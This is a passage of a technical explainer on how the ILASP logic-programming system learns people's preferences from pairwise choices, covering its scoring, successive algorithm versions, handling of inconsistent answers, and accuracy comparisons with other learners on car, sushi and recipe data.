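Even when every attribute is present, the declarations may exclude a particular combination. Consider a traveller who wants to minimize the distance walked through dangerous areas. This rule needs a variable for the leg, one for its length and one for its crime rating, and `#maxv(2)` allows only two. ILASP can count dangerous walks or add up the length of all walks, but it can't add up the length of the dangerous ones. The user could raise the limit, or define the idea in the background knowledge:

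```
danger_walk(L, D) :- leg_mode(L, walk), leg_distance(L, D),
                     leg_crime_rating(L, C), C > 3.
```

With a matching `#modeo` line, a rule could then use `danger_walk(L, D)` as a single condition with two variables. But the user would have to think of this preference and choose the threshold of 3 before ILASP could find it.

Allowing everything isn't practical, because hypothesis spaces grow quickly. The manual's timetable task has three `#modeo` lines, one constant, one weight and two levels, and these already produce 64 candidate rules. The declarations in Law and colleagues' timetable experiment produced 184. A hypothesis can be any subset of the candidate rules, so those 184 rules give 184 hypotheses with one rule, 16,836 with two and 1,021,384 with three. Dropping negative weights would have halved the rules to 92, but then ILASP could not have learned any rewards.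 Larger spaces make the search slower, so users have a reason to declare as little as they can.

Some of the evidence for ILASP comes from experiments in which the declarations were certain to put a correct answer in the hypothesis space. For the timetable experiment, Law and colleagues created artificial academics by picking one to three rules at random from the same 184 that ILASP then searched. They created artificial travellers for their journey experiments in a similar way. Nobody can guarantee that the hypothesis space contains a correct answer for a real person. For real people's rankings of sushi, Law and colleagues expected that some participants might care about a feature missing from the data, so that no available list of rules would fit all their choices. They therefore allowed ILASP to get some choices wrong, even though every participant had given a consistent ranking.

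## How does ILASP find the best set of rules?

When ILASP may get some choices wrong, it weighs those mistakes against the length of the list, as in the journey task. Law and colleagues define this trade-off as a score for every hypothesis *H*, and ILASP looks for the lowest:

score(*H*) = number of conditions in *H* + total penalty of the examples *H* gets wrong

A compulsory example has an infinite penalty, so ILASP cannot choose a hypothesis that gets one wrong. The length of a weak constraint counts only the conditions in its body, not its weight or priority level, so reordering the rules or turning a rule's penalty into a reward leaves the length unchanged.

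### Scoring a small example

Suppose a buyer compares four cars that differ only in fuel (hybrid or petrol) and body type, and makes four strict choices, each with a penalty of 1:

1. the hybrid sedan over the petrol sedan
2. the hybrid sedan over the petrol SUV
3. the hybrid SUV over the petrol sedan
4. the hybrid sedan over the hybrid SUV

Here are the scores of five hypotheses that ILASP could consider:

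| Rules, most important first | Conditions | Choices wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Hybrids are better | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sedans are better | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hybrids are better; sedans are better | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sedans are better; hybrids are better | 2 | 1 | 3 |

With no rules, all four cars tie, so none of the four choices fits. "Hybrids are better" fits the first three choices but leaves the hybrid sedan and the hybrid SUV tied, so it scores 2, with 1 for its condition and a penalty of 1 for the fourth choice. Adding the sedan rule below it removes the penalty but adds a condition, so the score is still 2. No hypothesis scores lower, because a score of 1 would require one condition that fits all four choices. The choices put three of the cars in strict order, and one condition can only divide the cars into two groups.

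There are therefore two best hypotheses, and they give different results for a pair the buyer never compared. The petrol sedan and the petrol SUV tie under the shorter list, but the sedan wins under the longer one. If the buyer gave the fourth answer twice, the longer list would have the better score, 2 against 3, because the penalty for getting an example wrong is added each time the example appears. In general, an extra rule with *n* conditions lowers the score only if it reduces the total penalty for mistakes by more than *n*.

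The size of the penalties can greatly change the result. *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* (D'Asaro, 2026) shows this with FastLAS, a faster relative of ILASP that can use a similar score. The task was to learn an access policy from 449 logged requests, each granted or denied. When the rules had to fit every request, FastLAS returned about 55 of them, some for a single user. With a penalty of 1 for each request the rules didn't fit, it returned about nine, because ignoring an odd request now added less to the score than writing a rule for it.

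### When several lists are best

Some tied rule sets differ only in wording. In Law and colleagues' 2015 interview example, every slot belongs to one of two courses, so a rule about slots "for course `c1`" means the same as an equally long rule about slots "not for course `c2`". Other tied sets, like the two car lists, differ in what they imply the person wants.

The 2015 algorithm returns all the best lists of rules, while later versions return only one. A person who reads that one list can't tell whether another fits equally well. FastLAS also returns a single list, and D'Asaro found that on one large task it gave 13 rules on every run, but the rules sometimes differed between runs.

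FastLAS has a command that can reveal such ties. Given a new situation, it returns the best hypothesis that predicts a certain outcome and the best one that doesn't. If the two have equal scores, the examples don't determine which prediction is right. An ILASP user could do much the same in two runs. The first would add "petrol sedan over petrol SUV" as a compulsory choice, and the second would require the opposite or a tie. In the car example, both runs would end with a score of 2, so the user would know to ask the buyer about that pair.

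### ILASP2: ruling out many hypotheses at once

ILASP translates the learning task into another answer set program, in which each answer set stands for a hypothesis, and runs it on a solver called Clingo. ILASP can't score every hypothesis in turn because there are too many. The 184 candidate rules in the timetable experiment, for example, have 2¹⁸⁴ subsets, or about 2.5 × 10⁵⁵.

The first version, ILASP1, tried hypothesis lengths in order, starting from zero. At each length, it listed every hypothesis that satisfied the positive examples but not the negative ones. It wrote a separate constraint to exclude each, so the number of constraints could become enormous. Then it looked for a hypothesis of that length that was still allowed.

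ILASP2, the 2015 algorithm, looks for the reason a hypothesis fails and excludes everything that fails for the same reason. It works like this:

1. ILASP2 writes a program whose answer sets represent the hypotheses that satisfy all the positive examples and brave orderings.
2. Clingo returns one of the shortest of these hypotheses. If any hypothesis of that length breaks a negative example or a cautious ordering, Clingo returns one that does.
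3. From the faulty hypothesis, ILASP2 extracts a *violating reason*. This is either an answer set that should not exist or a pair of answer sets in the wrong order.
4. ILASP2 adds rules to the program that exclude every hypothesis with this fault, and goes back to step 2.
5. When Clingo returns a hypothesis without a fault, ILASP2 stops.

Step 2 uses the same kind of cost that ranks cars. In the translated program, a hypothesis of length *n* costs 2*n* if it has a fault and 2*n* + 1 if it doesn't. Shorter hypotheses therefore come first, and faulty ones come before others of the same length. If the lowest cost is odd, no faulty hypothesis of that length is left, so ILASP2 can stop.

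In the small timetable example from earlier, one reason can exclude half of the hypotheses. The academic prefers two interviews on Monday to any timetable that uses the first slot on each day. Suppose the only candidate rules are W1, W2 and W3, which penalize having any interviews, each day used and each interview, respectively. They form eight hypotheses, including the empty one. Clingo returns the empty hypothesis first, and all timetables tie under it. ILASP2 might then record the reason that two interviews on Monday must be preferred to one on each day. W1 and W3 each penalize these two timetables equally, so the reason excludes all four hypotheses without W2. In the next round, Clingo returns W2 alone, which has no fault.

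ILASP2 might instead have recorded that two interviews on Monday must beat four interviews over both days. W3 passes that test, so ILASP2 would have needed another round to exclude it.

Law and colleagues compared ILASP1 and ILASP2 on learning the rules of sudoku, a task with 283 candidate rules and no preferences. ILASP1 found 332,437 faulty hypotheses before it reached a solution and took 486.2 seconds. ILASP2 needed only nine violating reasons and took 0.69 seconds, making it about 700 times faster.

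### ILASP2i: using only the choices that matter

Violating reasons don't help with the car survey, because its choices are all brave orderings between fully described cars. ILASP2 handles these in step 1, so no faults arise. The survey is difficult because the translated program gets large. Its size grows roughly in proportion to the number of positive examples plus twice the number of brave orderings, so one person's ten cars and 45 choices would make it about 100 times as large as the candidate rules alone.

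ILASP2i, from 2016, starts with no examples and adds them only as needed. It finds the best hypothesis for the examples it has collected, checks that hypothesis against the full set, and adds one example that the hypothesis gets wrong. With the buyer's four choices made compulsory, the search could go like this:

- With no choices collected, the best hypothesis is empty. It gets choice 1 wrong, so ILASP2i adds choice 1.
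- "Hybrids are better" fits choice 1 but gets choice 4 wrong.
- "Hybrid sedans are good" is a single rule with two conditions that fits choices 1 and 4. It leaves the hybrid SUV and the petrol sedan tied, so it gets choice 3 wrong.
- "Hybrids are better; sedans are better" fits choices 1, 3 and 4. It also fits choice 2, so ILASP2i returns it.

ILASP2i never had to include choice 2 in its search for rules. It also dropped the rule about hybrid sedans, because it learns a completely new hypothesis in each round.

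According to Law and colleagues, ILASP2i can be more than a hundred times faster than ILASP2 on tasks with hundreds of examples. Law also ran both systems on 2,100 tasks with artificial timetable preferences, stopping each run after 600 seconds. ILASP2 ran out of time on 107 tasks and ILASP2i on 3.

Penalties remove much of this advantage. If a rule has three conditions and each choice has a penalty of 1, ignoring up to three choices is no worse than adding the rule. ILASP2i may have to collect four similar choices, one per round, before the penalties for ignoring them exceed the rule's length. With many such examples, it can be even slower than ILASP2.

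### ILASP3 and ILASP4: turning examples into conditions

ILASP3, released in 2017, translates an example into conditions on the hypothesis itself, such as "it must contain at least one of these rules and none of those". Once ILASP3 has these conditions, it can search for the best hypothesis without going back to the cars or timetables. Law (2021), in *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming*, describes the method as a cycle of four steps:

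1. *Hypothesis search.* ILASP finds the hypothesis with the lowest score according to the conditions collected so far.
2. *Counterexample search.* It looks for an example that this hypothesis gets wrong even though it meets all the conditions collected for that example. If there is none, ILASP returns the hypothesis.
3. *Conflict analysis.* It works out a new condition that the hypothesis would have had to meet to get the example right.
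4. *Constraint propagation.* It checks whether other examples require the same condition.

The name "conflict-driven" comes from solvers that record why a search path failed so they can avoid other paths that would fail for the same reason.

Step 4 solves the problem that slows ILASP2i down. Suppose the buyer had also compared five other pairs of cars that differed only in fuel, and had chosen the hybrid each time. A hypothesis that doesn't favour hybrids gets choice 1 and all five of these choices wrong. ILASP3 can detect this once it has analysed choice 1, so it gives the hypothesis a penalty of 6 at once instead of adding 1 in each of six rounds. Law found that ILASP4 was much slower without this step on a task with 20% wrong labels.

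The conditions collected so far give every hypothesis an estimated score, which leaves out mistakes that ILASP has not yet discovered. The estimate can therefore be too low but never too high. With the buyer's original four choices, each with a penalty of 1, the search could go like this:

| Choices translated | Hypothesis returned | Estimated score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No rules | 0 | 4 |
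| 1 | No rules | 1 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | Hybrids are better | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | Hybrids are better | 2 | 2 |

In the last row, the estimate matches the true score, so ILASP3 can stop without translating choice 3. Every other hypothesis has an estimate of at least 2, and its true score can't be lower than its estimate.

ILASP3 translates each example into conditions that a hypothesis meets exactly when it gets the example right. These conditions can become very long, so ILASP4 uses shorter ones that are necessary but may not be sufficient. Law illustrates this with six candidate rules about a coin and an example in which it lands heads and not tails. Three of the rules can produce heads, so the hypothesis must contain at least one of them. But a hypothesis that makes the coin show both heads and tails also meets this condition. ILASP4 may therefore have to return to the same example later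 and add another condition, but each round usually takes less time.

Law compared the versions by having them learn when a graph is Hamiltonian, meaning that a round trip along its lines can visit every point exactly once. The task doesn't involve preferences, but it shows how mislabelled examples affect each version. ILASP4a and ILASP4b are variants of ILASP4, and ILASP4a uses the shorter conditions. Times are in seconds.

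| Examples | ILASP2i | ILASP3 | ILASP4a | ILASP4b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 graphs, all labelled correctly | 3.09 | 64.12 | 4.51 | 2.59 |
| 60 graphs, 5% mislabelled | 237.12 | 35.67 | 8.98 | 5.78 |
| 120 graphs, 5% mislabelled | over 1,800 | 68.31 | 25.11 | 21.57 |
| 180 graphs, 5% mislabelled | over 1,800 | 62.98 | 46.95 | 43.59 |

Newer versions are sometimes slower. In one task, an agent learns which moves it may make in a grid, and none of the examples are mislabelled. ILASP2i took 2.56 seconds on this task, ILASP3 almost 1,092 and ILASP4b about 12.

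Law expects ILASP3 and ILASP4 to perform about equally when each example can have only one answer set, because the complete conditions are then less likely to become long. Fully described cars and journeys are of this kind. ILASP4's shorter conditions should therefore help most with partly described options, such as half-filled timetables.

Users can also replace ILASP4's conflict analysis with their own. *Efficient lifting of symmetry breaking constraints for complex combinatorial problems* (2022) does this for a configuration problem on which even the two methods that produce shorter conditions were too slow. The replacement brought significant improvements.

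### What ILASP guarantees

Law proves that the conflict-driven method always finishes and that it returns a hypothesis with the lowest possible score whenever a solution exists. If none exists, the method reports that the task is unsatisfiable. The proof assumes that the task becomes a finite program once the solver has replaced its variables with values, and that the computer has enough time and memory.

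ILASP2 has a similar guarantee, so the later versions find the best hypotheses faster but don't find better ones. In Law's Hamiltonian experiments, ILASP3 and both variants of ILASP4 had the same average accuracy. The guarantee covers only the score, so if several hypotheses tie for the lowest score, any of them counts as optimal.

Law and colleagues also worked out how hard the learning problem is in the worst case for tasks without variables. Their results refer to NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly.

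- *Verification* asks whether a given hypothesis is a solution. This question is DP-complete, which means that it is among the hardest questions that combine an NP question with the opposite of one. The computer must show that certain answer sets exist, as positive examples require, and that others don't, as negative examples require.
- *Satisfiability* asks whether a task has any solution. It is Σ₂ᴾ-complete (read "sigma-two-P"), a class thought to be harder still, because one search contains another. The computer must find a hypothesis for which no answer set breaks a negative example or a cautious ordering, and checking a single hypothesis can already require a long search.

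Allowing penalties doesn't move either question into a harder complexity class. Satisfiability also stays in the same class when a task includes weak constraints and orderings.

Choices between fully described options avoid much of this difficulty. To check a list of rules against the car survey, a computer just adds up each car's score and compares the totals. If every choice has a finite penalty, the empty list is always a solution. Finding the best list is hard because each extra candidate rule doubles the number of possible lists.

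### Why greedy learners can miss the best list

Older ILP systems such as Aleph and Progol build a hypothesis one rule at a time. They take a positive example that no rule explains yet, add a rule that explains it without fitting a negative example, and repeat. They don't remove earlier rules. This method, called a cover loop, is fast because each step considers only one new rule.

Suppose there are six choices and three candidate rules of equal length. Rule A explains choices 1 to 4, rule B explains 1, 2 and 5, and rule C explains 3, 4 and 6. A greedy learner that starts with choice 1 and picks the rule that explains the most choices will take A. It then needs B for choice 5 and C for choice 6, ending with three rules. B and C alone explain all six choices, but the learner does not go back and remove A.

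With rules like Aleph's, a greedy learner produces an unnecessarily long list. With weak constraints, an early commitment can make a later choice impossible to explain. Suppose ILASP is set to allow only one rule per priority level, and a greedy learner begins with choice 4 and puts "sedans are better" at the top level. It can then never explain why the buyer prefers the hybrid SUV to the petrol sedan, because nothing at a lower level can outweigh the sedan rule. Adding a new rule above the existing ones could also reverse choices that the learner had already explained correctly.

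Law says that most systems for learning answer set programs avoid cover loops because of this kind of interference. ILASP2i also adds examples one at a time, but it avoids the problem by building a new hypothesis from scratch in each round and checking all the examples again.

### FastLAS and other recent systems

Every version of ILASP described so far has the weakness of generating all the candidate rules before it starts searching. FastLAS avoids this and still guarantees a best hypothesis. It uses each example to build a small set of rules from which at least one best hypothesis can be formed. In a small demonstration by D'Asaro, the same declarations gave ten candidate rules in ILASP and one in FastLAS. The FastLAS project describes the system as much less general than ILASP but significantly more scalable. Researchers use it where large rule spaces are a problem. For instance, *LearnAD*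 (2026) uses it to learn rules that classify Alzheimer's disease from brain networks.

But FastLAS can't learn preferences from pairs, so Fossemò and colleagues used ILASP for their recipe study, even though it needs more computation. D'Asaro, who also worked on that study, confirmed in July 2026 that FastLAS 2.2.0 still can't learn weak constraints from ordering examples. It doesn't support ordering examples or `#modeo` declarations, and it rejects weak constraints as syntax errors.

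D'Asaro works around this by asking which dishes a person likes instead of which of two they prefer. FastLAS learned from six invented sushi dishes that the person likes seafood with an oiliness of at least 3. Like the ratings that earlier ILP systems learned, this rule can't rank two dishes the person likes.

The FastLAS project also has a separate program, FastLOAS, that does learn weak constraints from pairs. According to *FastLAS's FastLOAS*, an undated page of the project's documentation, each option must have exactly one answer set, which is true of cars, journeys and recipes. Each choice can have a penalty, but the notation has no operator for a tie, so a user can't record that two cars are equally good.

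Another recent approach can search larger spaces but generally can't guarantee that it has found the best program. *Learning Answer Set Programs with Aggregates via Sampling and Genetic Programming* (Azzolini, 2025) presents GENTIANS, which uses a genetic algorithm to repeatedly vary candidate programs and select among them. It found accurate programs even when there were millions of candidate rules.

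ILASP's method appears to have changed little since Law described ILASP4. *Bridging Logic Programming and Deep Learning for Explainability through ILASP* (2025) still describes it as conflict-driven, and D'Asaro's 2026 examples use version 4.

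## How many choices are needed, and what if they contradict each other?

Most of the evidence on how many choices ILASP needs comes from Law and colleagues' artificial academics and travellers, whose true rules are known.

### Learning from consistent choices

In the timetable experiment, Law and colleagues gave ILASP2 up to 20 choices from each of 100 academics and repeated every test with 20 different sets of choices. They compared the learned rules with the true ones on all 130,816 pairs of complete timetables, since the nine interview slots allow 512 timetables. About ten choices were enough to reach an average accuracy of 90%.

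The timetables in those choices had at least five of their nine slots settled. With emptier timetables, even 20 choices taught ILASP almost nothing.

A rough calculation shows why ten choices can be so informative. The 184 candidate rules form about 1.04 million lists of up to three rules. If every choice ruled out half of the remaining lists, 20 choices would be enough to identify one (2²⁰ is about 1.05 million). Ten choices would leave about a thousand lists, but many of those could rank most timetables the same way. Doubling the number of candidate rules would multiply the number of three-rule lists by about eight, which would require only three more choices. Adding candidate rules therefore slows the search much more than it increases the number of choices a person must make. These figures are a best case, because real questions rarely split the remaining lists so evenly.

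Accuracy was lower for journeys. Law and colleagues found that it levelled off at around 85% after roughly 20 choices. In all of these choices the traveller preferred one journey, and the learned rules often failed to predict ties. Suppose a traveller only wants to take as few buses as possible, and in every recorded choice the journey with fewer buses is also shorter. "Shortest total distance" then fits the choices as well as "fewest buses", and each rule has one condition. But the distance rule ranks the shorter of two one-bus journeys higher, although the traveller likes them equally. Recording one such tie would rule out the distance rule. Law and colleagues added the `=` operator to record ties and repeated the experiment with ties as half of the examples. Accuracy rose to around 93% after 40 choices.

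### Learning when some choices are wrong

In a later journey experiment, half of the examples were strict choices and half were ties. Law and colleagues deliberately made 5%, 10% or 20% of the examples wrong by replacing `<` with `>` or `=` with `!=`. Even with 20% wrong, ILASP3 reached an average accuracy of over 90%, and its results were similar at all three error rates.

ILASP3 handles random mistakes well because they have little in common. If 40 of 200 choices are wrong and a list of rules gets a penalty of 1 for each choice it doesn't fit, the true rules score 40 plus their length. Another list can beat that score only by fitting some wrong choices without losing as many right ones, and few short lists can do this.

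The results were so good that Law and colleagues checked whether the hypothesis space was so restrictive that ILASP could learn only accurate lists, however bad the data. When they raised the error rate to 40%, accuracy fell to just under 80%. Once more than half of the examples are wrong, the best-scoring rules can be the opposite of the true ones. Law and colleagues saw this in a task about numbers, where ILASP3 learned "greater than or equal to" instead of "less than".

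These experiments only show how ILASP performs when the hypothesis space contains a correct list of no more than three rules and any mistakes are random. A real traveller who thought 5 on the crime scale meant "very safe" would make the same mistake repeatedly, and ILASP could learn it as a preference. The experiment also didn't include false ties, such as a tired person answering "neither" to finish faster. For real car buyers, Law and colleagues trained ILASP on 36 to 41 choices per person, but didn't vary the number to see how many it needed.

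### Why no list can fit a cycle

If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and ILASP must satisfy all three choices, no solution exists because A would have to rank above itself.

Law and colleagues prove two theorems about when a solution exists, assuming that the learner may use any rule at all. The first says that a solution is certain if three conditions hold:

- The background knowledge allows every option.
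- No option's description is a special case of another option's description or of a negative example.
- The orderings contain no cycle.

By the second theorem, no solution exists if the cautious orderings alone form a cycle. A solution may still exist if the cycle includes brave orderings and the options are half-filled timetables, but a cycle of strict choices among fully described cars always rules one out.

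The first theorem is weaker than it seems. With unlimited rules, a list could give each of the ten cars its own penalty, which would fit any ranking but wouldn't help rank an eleventh car. In practice, the user limits the hypothesis space, and a set of choices without a cycle may then have no solution.

Finite penalties let ILASP give up some choices. Suppose the first two choices in the cycle have a penalty of 3, "C over A" has a penalty of 1, and engine size increases from A to B to C. "Smaller engines are better" then has a score of 2, one for its condition and one for giving up "C over A". Any list that gave up one of the other choices instead would have a score of at least 4. The user can therefore protect the choices that the person felt sure about by giving them higher penalties.

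If all three penalties are 1, ignoring any one of the choices adds the same penalty. ILASP then selects the ranking that takes the fewest conditions to describe, but the number of conditions doesn't indicate which answer was a mistake.

Penalties can also protect rare examples. In a task about recognizing meetings in video, Law and colleagues had 24,530 examples, but the group of people meeting changed in only 22 of them. They gave each of those 22 a penalty of 100, because with a penalty of 1 ILASP3 would probably have ignored them and returned an empty list of rules.

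### Slips, missing attributes and intransitive preferences

A choice may not fit because the person made a mistake, the data lack an attribute that mattered, or the person's preferences don't form a ranking.

Slips often cause cycles, but not always. Suppose a buyer has a clear ranking of ten cars and answers one of the 45 questions wrongly. If the question compares the best car with the worst, the wrong answer creates eight cycles of three cars, one for each car in between. If it compares two neighbours in the ranking, the answers still form a consistent ranking, with those two cars swapped. Nine of the 45 pairs are neighbours, so a fifth of possible single slips cause no contradiction.

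A missing attribute usually causes no contradiction either, so the sushi rankings could depend on one even though they are consistent. The clearest sign of a missing attribute is a strict preference between two options with identical descriptions, which no rule based on those descriptions can reproduce. A missing attribute that changes between questions, such as the weather, can also produce a cycle.

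The best-known evidence that some preferences don't form a ranking is *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) by the psychologist Amos Tversky. He offered students pairs of gambles from a set of five. From the first gamble to the last, the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. The students saw the chance as a shaded part of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked much alike. Several students tended to choose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles but the better chance between the first and the last, so their preferences formed a cycle.

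Tversky's explanation was that people ignore a small difference in one attribute but not a large one. Weak constraints can't express this, because any difference in cost counts, however small. Grouping the chances into bands wouldn't help, since the bands would still form a ranking.

Suppose a student chose the larger prize in nine of the ten pairs, and the higher chance of winning only when comparing the two extreme gambles. With a penalty of 1 for each choice a rule gets wrong, "larger prizes are better" would have the best possible score, 2. ILASP would treat the student's deliberate exception the same way as a mistake. It might also return "the lower the chance of winning, the better", which fits equally well because the prize falls whenever the chance rises.

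Later researchers questioned how common such cycles are. Tversky had selected eight of 18 students for the main experiment after a preliminary session, and had shown them each pair 20 times. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in *Statistical Issues in Measurement* (1985) and found a statistically significant violation for only one of the eight. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued that a cycle in someone's majority choices doesn't prove that their preferences are cyclic. For example, a person might rank three options A, B, C on one day, B, C, A on the next and C, A, B on the third. Each day's ranking is consistent, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A on two days out of three. Regenwetter and colleagues found that data from many studies designed to produce intransitive choices fit this kind of variation.

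A changing ranking is no easier for ILASP, which returns one list for all the choices. It does matter for deciding what to do about a misfit:

| Cause | Do the choices contain a cycle? | Would the person answer the same way again? |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually | Probably not |
| Missing attribute | No, if it stays the same for each option | Yes |
| Changing ranking | Often | Not always |
| Intransitive preference | Yes | Usually |

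ILASP can't distinguish these causes, because a choice that doesn't fit adds the same penalty whatever the reason. The user can look for cycles before running ILASP and ask some of the questions again. If there are no cycles, the user can also make every choice compulsory. If ILASP then finds no solution, the hypothesis space can't express the ranking, perhaps because an attribute is missing.

These checks need more questions than learning a ranking does. Nine answers, each comparing two cars next to each other in the ranking, would be enough to rank ten cars, but they could never contradict each other. Answers about the other 36 pairs can reveal contradictions.

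### "Neither" answers

Ties are harder to fit than strict choices because the two options' penalties must match at every level. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2022) note in *Using Inductive Logic Programming to globally approximate Neural Networks for preference learning* that such a match is statistically less likely, and they found that ILASP predicted ties poorly.

ILASP can also learn rules that get ties wrong when it balances mistakes against length. Suppose a buyer compares five cars that differ only in engine size, answers "neither" for the four pairs of neighbouring sizes, and prefers the smaller engine in the other six pairs. Each wrong answer adds a penalty of 1. Under the declarations from the car survey, the best list is "smaller engines are better". It gets all four ties wrong and has a score of 5, while the empty list gets the six strict choices wrong and has a score of 6.

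If the user also allowed comparisons, the rule "engines above 4.5 litres are worse" would score 4. It fits three of the four ties but wrongly treats 2.5 and 4.5 litres as equal. No list can fit all ten answers, because any list that ties A with B and B with C must also tie A with C.

In the recipe data, strict choices outnumber ties by almost five to one, so ILASP usually gains more by separating two recipes than by keeping them equal. The opposite happens when nearly all the examples are ties. Fossemò and colleagues trained ILASP to imitate a neural network's answers for recipes close to a particular pair. When about 90–95% of the training pairs were ties, ILASP returned an empty list of rules, which makes every pair a tie.

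Many of the ties in the recipe data may not be real. Some are pairs that a participant's overlapping lists ordered differently, but others are pairs that never appeared in the same list. Fossemò and colleagues filled in these missing pairs by following chains, so that A over B and B over C gave A over C. If no chain connected two recipes, or equally long chains pointed in opposite directions, they marked the pair as uncertain. On average, about 37 of a person's 210 pairs (17.44%) were uncertain. Only nine pairs appeared in two lists, so at least three-quarters of the uncertain pairs came from missing or conflicting chains.

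Even so, Fossemò and colleagues recorded every uncertain pair as `=`, as if the person liked both recipes equally. They could have left out the pairs that nobody had compared, but leaving out every tie would bring back the problem from the first journey experiment. A survey could avoid both problems by offering "equally good" and "can't decide" as separate answers.

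## How accurate are the rules beside neural networks and other learners?

The first comparisons of ILASP with other preference learners used the car survey and a set of sushi rankings. Qomariyah and Kazakov (2017), in *Learning Binary Preference Relations*, ran three older methods on the choices of 60 people from each dataset. A year later, Law and colleagues ran ILASP3 on the same datasets. Neither group tried a neural network, but Fossemò and colleagues did in their recipe study, so that study provides the most evidence about how much accuracy is lost by using readable rules.

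### Cars and sushi

In the sushi dataset, each person ranked ten kinds of sushi, which gives 45 choices per person, as in the car survey. Seven attributes describe each kind, including its oiliness, its price and how often people eat it. The three older methods work like this:

- A *support vector machine* treats each pair as a point in space and looks for the straight boundary that best separates the pairs where the first option wins from those where it loses.
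- A *decision tree* asks a series of questions about one attribute at a time, such as "is the second car a sedan?"
- Aleph, the ILP system mentioned earlier, learns rules such as "car A is better than car B if A is a hybrid and B is not".

Both groups tested their learners by ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the pairs into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. The average accuracies were:

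| Learner | Cars | Sushi |
|---|---|---|
| ILASP3 | 88.0% | 84% |
| Support vector machine | 83.2% | 76% |
| Decision tree | 74.7% | 81% |
| Aleph | 72.9% | 78% |

Guessing would score 50%. ILASP3 came first on both datasets, while the support vector machine came second on cars and last on sushi. How the attributes were coded may explain that drop. Qomariyah and Kazakov gave the support vector machine every car attribute as a code number. If they did the same with the twelve sushi categories, a straight boundary would have had to treat category 8 as twice the value of category 4, even though the numbers are only labels.

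The support vector machine's accuracy on cars had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. If this is the spread among the 60 people, the average is uncertain by about 1.5 points, so ILASP3's lead of almost five points is probably not due to chance. Law and colleagues don't give a spread for ILASP3.

The learners had slightly different information about engine size. Qomariyah and Kazakov reduced the five sizes to small, medium and large, apparently putting both 3.5 and 4.5 litres in medium. ILASP3 had all five sizes, so it could learn a preference that the other three learners could only approximate.

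Another difference probably helped the older methods. Qomariyah and Kazakov gave those methods each pair twice, once in the right order and once reversed and marked as wrong, which made 90 examples per person. They don't mention keeping the two copies together when they split the examples into ten parts. If they split them at random, the reverse of a test pair was in the training data about 91% of the time.

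The copies also make the scoring more lenient for Aleph. If none of its rules applies to a pair, Aleph rejects both copies and gets one of them right. ILASP3 gets no credit when it ranks two cars as equal but the person preferred one.

Law and colleagues suggest two reasons for ILASP3's lead over Aleph. Aleph adds one rule at a time, so it may miss the best set. Weak constraints can also express preferences that Aleph's rules can't. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate the two explanations.

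*Learning from Ordinal Data with Inductive Logic Programming in Description Logic* describes a logic-based learner by Qomariyah and Kazakov that outperformed all three older methods, including Aleph, on pairwise choices. Law and colleagues' comparison doesn't include this learner.

### What the held-back pairs test

Many of the test pairs in a random split follow from the training pairs. Suppose someone has ranked ten kinds of sushi consistently, and a tester holds back four or five of the 45 pairs at random. Chains of other choices are enough to infer almost all of the pairs except the nine that are neighbours in the ranking. By this rough calculation, about 77% of the held-back pairs follow from the training pairs on average.

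A program that ignored the sushi could therefore get about 88% of the answers right by following chains where they exist and guessing the rest. All four learners scored lower on the sushi rankings, which contained no contradictions. On consistent answers about cars, ILASP3 scored about the same as such a program would.

The program would be useless for a new dish, and a random split hardly tests whether the learners would do any better. The table above is therefore weak evidence that any of the four learned what people like about cars or sushi.

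Law and colleagues' harder test on the car survey holds back all nine pairs involving one car. It is much better evidence because the chain-following program could only guess, and so would score 50%. ILASP3 scored 86.3%, only 1.7 points less than on the random split and more than the older methods scored on that easier test. Nobody ran the older methods on the harder test, so we don't know how much their scores would have dropped.

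Even this test covers only ten cars, which Qomariyah and Kazakov list. All four hybrids among them are automatics. Manual hybrids make up a quarter of the 40 cars that the attributes allow, but no test pair contains one. The rules "hybrids first" and "hybrid automatics first" would therefore get the same score, although they treat manual hybrids differently.

### Neural networks on the recipe data

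Fossemò and colleagues took the 100 most popular savoury recipes from about 4,000 on an Italian cooking website. Each recipe has a category, a cost, a difficulty, a preparation time, and a list of ingredients and cooking methods, each with a number for its importance. Spaghetti alla carbonara, for example, is a first course with a cost of 2 out of 5, a difficulty of 2 out of 4, and a preparation time of 25 minutes.

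The recipes contain 277 ingredients, too many for a survey or for ILASP. The researchers grouped them into 36 classes, such as dry pasta and soft cheese, and then into 12 broader groups, such as pasta and dairy.

Each of a person's 210 pairs has one of three labels (first preferred, second preferred or uncertain). The researchers trained a separate network for each person on 157 of the pairs and tested it on the other 53. They chose the networks' design in two stages, first comparing ways of computing each node's output and of adjusting the weights, then comparing layer sizes, learning speeds and safeguards against memorizing the training data.

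The final design includes dropout, which switches off a random 10% of the nodes at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them.

The network's inputs came from *principal component analysis*, a standard way to summarize many features with fewer numbers. It combines features that tend to vary together into new features, called components. The first component is the combination that varies most from recipe to recipe. The second is the one that varies most among combinations unrelated to the first, and so on.

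Fossemò and colleagues kept every component that varied at least as much as the average original feature. This left 17 components per recipe, which retain about 76% of the variation among recipes.

For ILASP, they used the same analysis in two different ways:

- In the *indirect* method, the components only help to select features. The researchers looked at the first eight components and kept the original features with unusually large weights in any of them. This left 15 of 48 features. ILASP then learned rules about real attributes, such as meat or stewing.
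- In the *direct* method, the components themselves are the attributes. ILASP then learns rules such as "the lower component 1, the better". Someone has to translate the component back into ingredients and cooking methods before the rule means anything to a reader.

Fossemò and colleagues mostly used ILASP to imitate the trained networks, but they also ran it on people's own answers, again with 157 training pairs and 53 test pairs, which allows a comparison with the networks. Their 2022 paper also gives results for two other opaque learners, a support vector machine and *nearest neighbours*, which labels a new pair using the most similar pairs in the training data.

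| Learner | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 82.72% | 83.26% | 82.43% |
| Support vector machine | 76.54% | 77.29% | 76.54% |
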